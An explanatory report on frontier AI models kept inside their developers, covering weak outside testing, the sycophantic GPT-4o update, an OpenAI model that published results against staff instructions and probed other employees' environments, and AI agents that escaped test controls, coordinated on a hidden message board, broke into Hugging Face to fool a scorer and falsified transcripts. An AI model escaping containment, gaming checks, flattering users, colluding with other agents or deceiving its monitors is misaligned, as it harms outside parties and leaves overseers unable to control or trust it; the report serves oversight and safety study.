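# AI models that are never released: missing outside testing, audits and public scrutiny, and ways to supply them

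## What a public release brings and an unreleased model misses

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude exist for some time before the public can use them. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The company then tests the model and usually launches it as a product. Employees may use it for much of the time before launch. Some models are never launched, and others go only to a few chosen customers.

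Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders have little means of checking this report. They learn most of what they know about any model because of its launch.

### Kinds of unreleased model

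An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use. The ones that matter most belong to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development. A model that writes the company's code is deployed, even if no customer ever sees it, but a model that engineers are still building is not yet deployed.

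Models stay unreleased for different reasons. Some are checkpoints, copies saved during training, and an early one can differ a good deal from the model on sale. The blogger thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Companies also keep helpful-only models for their staff to use in research and testing. They don't release these models because they lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so they comply with anything. Companies use other models, called research models, for scientific work without offering them as products. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used a "research" version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

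A restricted release gives access to a limited set of approved partners. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers and called the arrangement a temporary step. A restricted release at least lets people outside the developer use the model, though customers who depend on the company for early access may be slow to criticise it in public.

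A company can also prepare a model for the public and then cancel the launch. Anthropic came close to this in the same month, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them. It did so to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models.

### How use inside the company differs

Kwon and Casper compared internal with external deployment on several points, of which these are the main ones:

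| | Launched to the public | Used inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Refusal training, content filters, limits on use | Fewer safeguards, sometimes a helpful-only version; may run code, start training runs and write to experimental code |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface, for anonymous users | Staff can change the model's instructions and tools; it may call on other AI systems with little human oversight |
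| Uses | Services for customers, at arm's length from sensitive data | Automating AI research, analysing detailed user data, planning strategy from confidential information |
| Visibility | User reports, independent research, press coverage, scrutiny by rivals | Whatever the company chooses to disclose |

A company uses the looser configuration because it controls the environment and the users are its employees, so it accepts more risk in return for better performance. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability somewhat, which gives staff a reason to want weaker ones, and that a company has less commercial reason to make a model reliable when no customer will use it. Both accounts are based largely on incentives. Stix and colleagues call their own comparison speculative, since companies had published so little about how they run models in-house, and Kwon and Casper mostly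 describe what internal systems might have permission to do. Internal safeguards are plausibly weaker, but only the companies know by how much.

Internal systems probably also change more often. Customers need a product to stay stable, so companies sell it in versions, which outsiders can test. A company can keep retraining an in-house system on its own data and connecting it to other systems without ever reaching anything that would count as a release.

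The public has a stake in the work unreleased models do, even if every released product is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a very active role in designing the next Claude. A company that uses its best model this way is privately deciding what the public will get and how soon.

### What a launch sets off

In the days or weeks before a launch, a developer may invite outsiders to test the model. Some of these tests are external red teaming, in which the outsiders try to make the model fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the faults. Others mainly measure the model's abilities and behavior. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, whether it could help plan laboratory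 work, and how well it could attack computer systems.

Tests like these help developers decide whether to release a model. An evaluation specialist explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that developers test, fix and test again before making that decision. A company that plans no release can still invite testers, but no upcoming release prompts it to. Stix and colleagues thought it likely that companies would then learn what an in-house model could do, good and bad, from employees using it, and would find some faults only after something had gone wrong.

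At launch, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, resistance to manipulation, false statements, deception of users and how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning. It includes results from Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and a short chapter on how OpenAI used the model internally. System cards let critics dispute specific claims. When Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, thezvi went through it section by section, agreed with the company's judgement on biological weapons and objected to its finding that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. A model that is never launched has no date by which a system card is due. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What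 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what a company should disclose about the models it uses only in-house.

A launch can also trigger legal duties. Kwon and Casper ask what happens if a law's obligations begin on "deployment", or when a company places a system "on the market", but the company only uses the system internally. Their clearest example is a federal bill introduced in the United States in September 2025, under which enforcement applies only to externally released systems. Other laws do mention internal use. Kwon and Casper identify unclear scope as one of three gaps, alongside one-off compliance checks and regulators' lack of information. Laws that refer to deployment may still cover unreleased models, since Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read more broadly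 than public or commercial release. Under either reading, a regulator must know that a model exists before it can apply the law, and a public release makes that easy to find out.

After a release, the public starts using the model. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people, in many more languages than any company's testers were likely to speak. These users include doctors, lawyers, journalists and security researchers who notice faults in their own fields and do not answer to the developer. Independent researchers can also test the model on tasks they choose. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI had tried six models on its own everyday work and that none of them, including the two at the top of its capability index, met the standard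 it expects of employees.

Rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic have also run safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said it did this because no single team could explore every useful test alone. Public bodies can also base advice on what they learn. In December 2026, after UK AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat its hardest hacking test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

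Public scrutiny finds problems that organised testing misses, but it is disorderly and comes late, when the model is already in use. According to Longpre, people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to tell nobody, email a single company or post about it on social media, and they have no legal protection when looking for most kinds of flaw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented one such miss in unusual detail. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

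OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual review, which the update had been through. Staff ran standard test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model. Safety tests mainly checked how the model might help a malicious user. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use.

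Results on the test sets generally looked good, and the trial users liked the model. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on that impression alone.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and reading user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model in training for users' thumbs-up ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers well, and OpenAI believed that this reward had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

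The small trial used real people but failed to catch the flattery, because it recorded ratings and preferences, and a flattering model does well on those. After the launch, OpenAI could hear from far more users and had evidence besides ratings.

The example makes public scrutiny look rather better than it is. Sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation, so a large group of users finds it quickly. Chat users would be much less likely to notice a model that quietly weakened a piece of software. Releasing the model also exposed the users who found the fault to its effects. If OpenAI had kept the same model in-house, it would have flattered only the company's own staff, but finding the fault would have depended on people like the expert testers, whose doubts OpenAI had already set aside once.

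### How deep outside testing goes

What invited testers can find depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access.

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model queries and read the answers. That is enough to run test sets and try to provoke bad behaviour. But nobody can test every possible input, so the auditor has to guess where to look and cannot reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

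White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and its activations, which are the values passing through the network as it handles an input. The auditor can use these to search for weaknesses far more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. The company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model for any of this, because it can run the auditor's experiments on its own servers.

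Casper and colleagues call the remaining kind outside-the-box access. It covers code, training data, documentation, details of how the company uses the model and the results of the company's internal tests, and in practice it includes talking to staff. This is probably the most important kind of access for a model used internally, because outsiders cannot learn by querying the model which of the company's systems it can change, or whether anyone is checking what it does there.

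Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a newer scheme in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It has three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and treats the length of the evaluation separately. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few who had early access were often rushed.

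*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The list is partial because many periods go unreported, and miclchen compiled it with Claude's help and spot-checked the results. METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. UK AISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days in early 2026, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The longest recent period on the list is for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

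Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones, adapt tests to the model or repeat those that failed. Companies keep evaluations short because longer ones occupy staff and may delay the release, and because the model may change so much in the meantime that the tested version is not the one released. Deeper access also raises the risk that trade secrets leak. Much of this pressure comes from the launch date, which is also why companies bring testers in. A model with no launch date could, in principle, get a slower and better examination than most public models have had.

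In September 2026 OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, pointed out that it named no partner and set no terms. The assessments began in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to look at training, testing and internal deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

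Evaluators are in a weak position. Companies choose them, often under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, October 2026). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Researchers also told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, a scientific problem that would remain even if evaluators had full freedom and plenty of time.

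### Harm before release

This lack of scrutiny matters because a model without public users can still do harm, though there is a good argument that it is safer than a released one, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. Keeping a skilled hacking model in-house, for example, denies it to criminals more reliably than any filter on a public product. METR, which has argued the opposite case harder than most, accepts that testing before launch can prevent many harms because so many of them would come from outside users.

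METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, compares AI models with products such as cars and toys, which undergo crash tests and choking tests before sale because the danger is to the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never buy it, and METR describes three ways this could happen before any release.

Someone could steal the model. Testing it before launch or leaving it switched off does little to address this risk, because the danger comes from a thief having the weights. METR observes that this makes training less reversible than use, since a company can stop using a model in a day, but a thief can take the weights as long as they exist. Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, while nobody outside the company knows what it can do. The model itself could also act in ways its developers did not intend.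 As an agent working inside the company, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure the weights before building stronger models, monitor what models do in-house, and disclose their policies on each of these. It compared the situation to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security starts long before there is a product.

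When METR published this argument, it mostly concerned future risks. Since then, Mills has attributed the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models acting on their own. For theft and insider misuse, METR offered reasoning and analogy but no actual case, which is weaker support, though a company would have little reason to publicise either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face episode that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose so early in development.

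The argument for withholding a model applies to misuse by the public and little else. Secrecy has a small added benefit, which METR concedes, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. But it also leaves everyone else unprepared. In METR's example, people may be fooled by photorealistic fakes if they don't know that a model can produce them and so haven't learned to distrust pictures. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company with excellent reasons to keep a model from the public can still let independent testers examine it.

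### Why companies may release less

The number of such models may grow. Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that competition could lead companies to release less of their best work. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that could do their job would be worth more inside the company than on sale. If the first company to reach human-level AI can expect to win most of the market, it also has a reason to withhold its strongest systems from competitors, who could otherwise buy access and learn from them. Income from customers now gives companies a reason to release their models, but it might come to look small by comparison.

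The primer acknowledges that its evidence was limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before launching it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024, a delay the primer itself describes as commendable caution. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. These cases show companies releasing late rather than not at all, and the leading developers have kept launching models at a rapid pace since.

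By November 2026, according to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Those who raised the idea feared that nobody could make the models safe enough to release. Some of them favoured a compromise in which the companies would keep their strongest models in-house but give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics, so that customers would benefit from models that had never been launched themselves.

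## Mathematical results from models that outsiders could not test

Mathematical results have given the public its clearest view of what unreleased models can do. A company can publish a proof without letting anyone use the model that wrote it, and mathematicians can check every step independently. A correct proof is good evidence that the model is capable, but almost no evidence of how it behaves over hours of unsupervised work on a company's computers. When OpenAI announced the first of these famous results, the model that produced it had already misbehaved inside the company.

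### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a carefully scaled grid that does slightly better, with the number of pairs growing as n raised to a power a little above 1. That power falls towards 1 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, which means that doubling the number of points gives about one per cent more than double the pairs.

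Erdős built his grid from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with richer number systems, keeping the scale fixed and moving to a richer system at each step. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal*, Sawin explains that the more obvious approach, taking ever larger pieces of one richer system, leads back to Erdős's old figure.

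The model was general-purpose, built to work alone for very long periods and not trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the successful attempt came two weeks before the article, so probably in early May.

Outsiders could examine the result thoroughly. Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI verified and shortened the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI released the paper with the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning. Within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine, other mathematicians had substantially improved the result without needing access to the model, which the public could not use.

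### The pause and the ten-week delay

OpenAI did not mention any misbehaviour in May. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the same model had acted outside its limits during limited internal use. In one case, the model published results that staff had told it to keep inside the company. OpenAI's existing safety tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

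Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* puts the gap between the unauthorised publication and its disclosure at ten weeks or more. Counting back from 20 July gives the following order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May or earlier | The model publishes results outside the company |
| 20 May | OpenAI announces the disproof |
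| Undisclosed | OpenAI pauses internal use and builds new evaluations and monitoring |
| "Several weeks" before 20 July | OpenAI restores limited internal use |
| 20 July | OpenAI describes the episode in public |

The model had therefore broken its instructions at least nine days before OpenAI announced the model's mathematical work. OpenAI gave no date for the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff were still using the model on the day of the announcement, or how long the misbehaviour continued before the company stopped it.

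Some outsiders had seen the unauthorised publication, an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already noticed it, and several record-setting entries built on its method. Opus 4.7, a model from the rival company Anthropic, also used the method and credited the source. OpenAI explained publicly only afterwards that its model had posted the entry against instructions.

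Repairs account for only part of the delay. A company has good reason to fix a weakness before describing it, and an investigation takes time, but OpenAI's staff had been using the model again for several weeks before the public heard about the problem.

OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing the model, since no law required it to, as Transformer points out. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though doing so set back its own progress. The same setback will be a reason not to pause next time, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company decided against a pause.

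### The evidence for resuming

OpenAI explains why its earlier controls were a poor fit for this model. Many safety controls check actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. Over a run of hours or days, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

The main new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole run. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and gave users a better view of long sessions. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. It reported that this kept the model behaving as intended for longer.

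OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of past internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention since.

This is thin evidence for such an important decision. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, the share of unwanted actions caught or the rate of false alarms. It acknowledged that the model would not always attempt the same thing twice, because of randomness and because staff could not rebuild the original conditions perfectly. The sessions also came from the period of misbehaviour that had prompted the redesign. Replaying them shows whether the company has dealt with known failures, but OpenAI had originally been surprised by a new kind of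 behaviour.

Outsiders also can't easily assess OpenAI's judgement of severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other computing environments without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI may be right that this did little harm, but someone less invested in the model might have graded it more severely, since the pause was about a model going where it had no permission to go. The good record after the return is reassuring only if the monitoring works, because OpenAI would not know about a circumvention that the monitoring missed. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions, and it did not report a second replay with the adjusted version.

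OpenAI named no outside reviewer for the replay, the safeguards or the decision to resume. An auditor with the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues describe could have read the session records on OpenAI's premises, graded the missed actions independently and tried to get new kinds of misbehaviour past the monitor.

### Internal use as a safety test

OpenAI concluded more broadly from the episode that limited internal use is itself a safety test. It argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never quite match real work. In its view, a company should therefore start with a few users, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong and build what it learns into the next round of tests.

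The argument is strong, and the episode supports it. The existing tests had missed the behaviour, and outside evaluators with a few days' access might easily have missed it too, because it showed up in long runs. Using a model in-house first also protects the public from a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

No one independent judges the result of such a test. OpenAI set the limits, watched for breaches, graded them and decided when the model had passed, while its own staff were eager to have the model back. Limited use also means fewer observers, most of whom probably do similar work, so they find the faults that arise in that work.

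The test also affected people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that failures of this sort resemble a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were never passengers. An unwanted contest entry is a very mild example, but a day after its account of the pause, OpenAI disclosed a far more serious one, the break-in at Hugging Face. Other developers also have a stake, since OpenAI said that these problems would not be unique to it and that it hoped its lessons would help others prepare. By that reasoning, the ten weeks of silence deprived other companies of time to prepare.

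### The local smoothing conjecture

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented new results from an "internal frontier model". The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), and released 722 manuscripts. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the average computing power used per result. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, but it included no safety results.

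An independent advisory group had asked for the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI didn't name the model, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could repeat the work. The proofs can be correct even if OpenAI's account of how they were produced is wrong. But a finished proof doesn't show how much a model can do without help, which is one of the first things a safety evaluator would want to know.

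OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries on 26 October. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus very strongly, but the conjecture holds that they do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October, had a version the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and then published both. This good news about an unreleased model reached the public in eight days, whereas the bad news in the spring had taken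 at least ten weeks.

Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* attributes the discoveries to OpenAI's internal models, which were not public. Neither that article nor the one in IT之家 names a model or reports any safety findings, though both describe the mathematics and OpenAI's arrangements with academics in detail. Unlike many safety evaluators, the academics who organise work on the results sign no confidentiality agreements and can publish their own conclusions.

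Publishing work in this way does let outsiders find faults. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, on 8 September. Four weeks later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem and that the paper contains something different. His team could find the mismatch because OpenAI had published both. Outsiders could not similarly compare OpenAI's account of its long-running model with the records of what that model did.

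### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic published even less about the model behind its most famous result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and a huge set of Lean files but no proof that a person could read, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

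Outsiders checked the proof quickly. Sutherland ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof and its statement of the problem, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

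International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted on the day that Alpöge had not said which version of Claude he used and that Anthropic had made no public statement. Later reports, including Mills's, identified it as an internal, unreleased version. In August Anthropic had described an unreleased research version of Claude that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven share of cases that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. About three months later Claude and Alpöge had the whole proof. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from a stronger model and how much from Alpöge's guidance or extra computing time.

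Press coverage of the proof mentions no safety tests of the model behind it. That week, the public learned about the behaviour of unreleased models only from unnamed insiders. Four days after Alpöge's note, Mills reported that the most advanced internal systems were giving deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's summary of the report does not say which company's systems did this, or whether they included the Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

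## The Hugging Face break-in and the investigation that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had tens of thousands of them working on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking problems, to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, then worked together for days against Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

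### The models and the damage

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a restricted release in June and has since become public. OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "pre-release" in its first statement on 21 July, but corrected this a week later, saying it was an internal-only prototype. The public might never have heard of this model without the attack.

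OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Afterwards it tested how much its usual protections would have mattered. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Stix and colleagues had argued that models have weaker safeguards in-house, but they could base this only on companies' incentives. OpenAI's figure covers one kind of misbehaviour on one set of problems, but it suggests that people who test the public product may learn little about how the same model behaves inside the company.

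Hugging Face was affected most. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered one account on each of four other online services. Between 13 and 19 July, agents took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

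### Missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service, security staff opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

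Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, the same day OpenAI published its account of the model it had paused in the spring. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

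OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident.

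### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, to investigate. They agreed terms on 29 July. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

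The investigators read more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the chain of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Most evaluators see far less before a launch.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the last visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on the much smaller sample that OpenAI first chose.

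METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A few agents refused, but many joined even though they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

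METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models were after the test's solutions. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had reached it by the permitted route. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check.

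Much of this began with tasks that probably had no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. An ordinary test score would have shown only that they failed.

The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments in which the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed, so it could not fully trust the transcripts as evidence.

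### Limits of the inquiry

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. The period excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI and METR also agreed on seven questions, about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and cooperation. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

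These omissions are serious because anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its next unreleased model would want to know those things. The Decoder reports that METR itself had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate how the worst ones arose from training, preferably with independent researchers in charge. The August inquiry did not go that far. OpenAI consulted the security company CrowdStrike about the intrusion, but CrowdStrike acted as an adviser to OpenAI.

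METR also couldn't run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it meant the investigators could only read about what the model had done, and couldn't change the instructions or the task to see whether it behaved differently.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR didn't catch them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. These problems weaken the report's detailed anecdotes more than its main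 counts, which the investigators could check against the message records.

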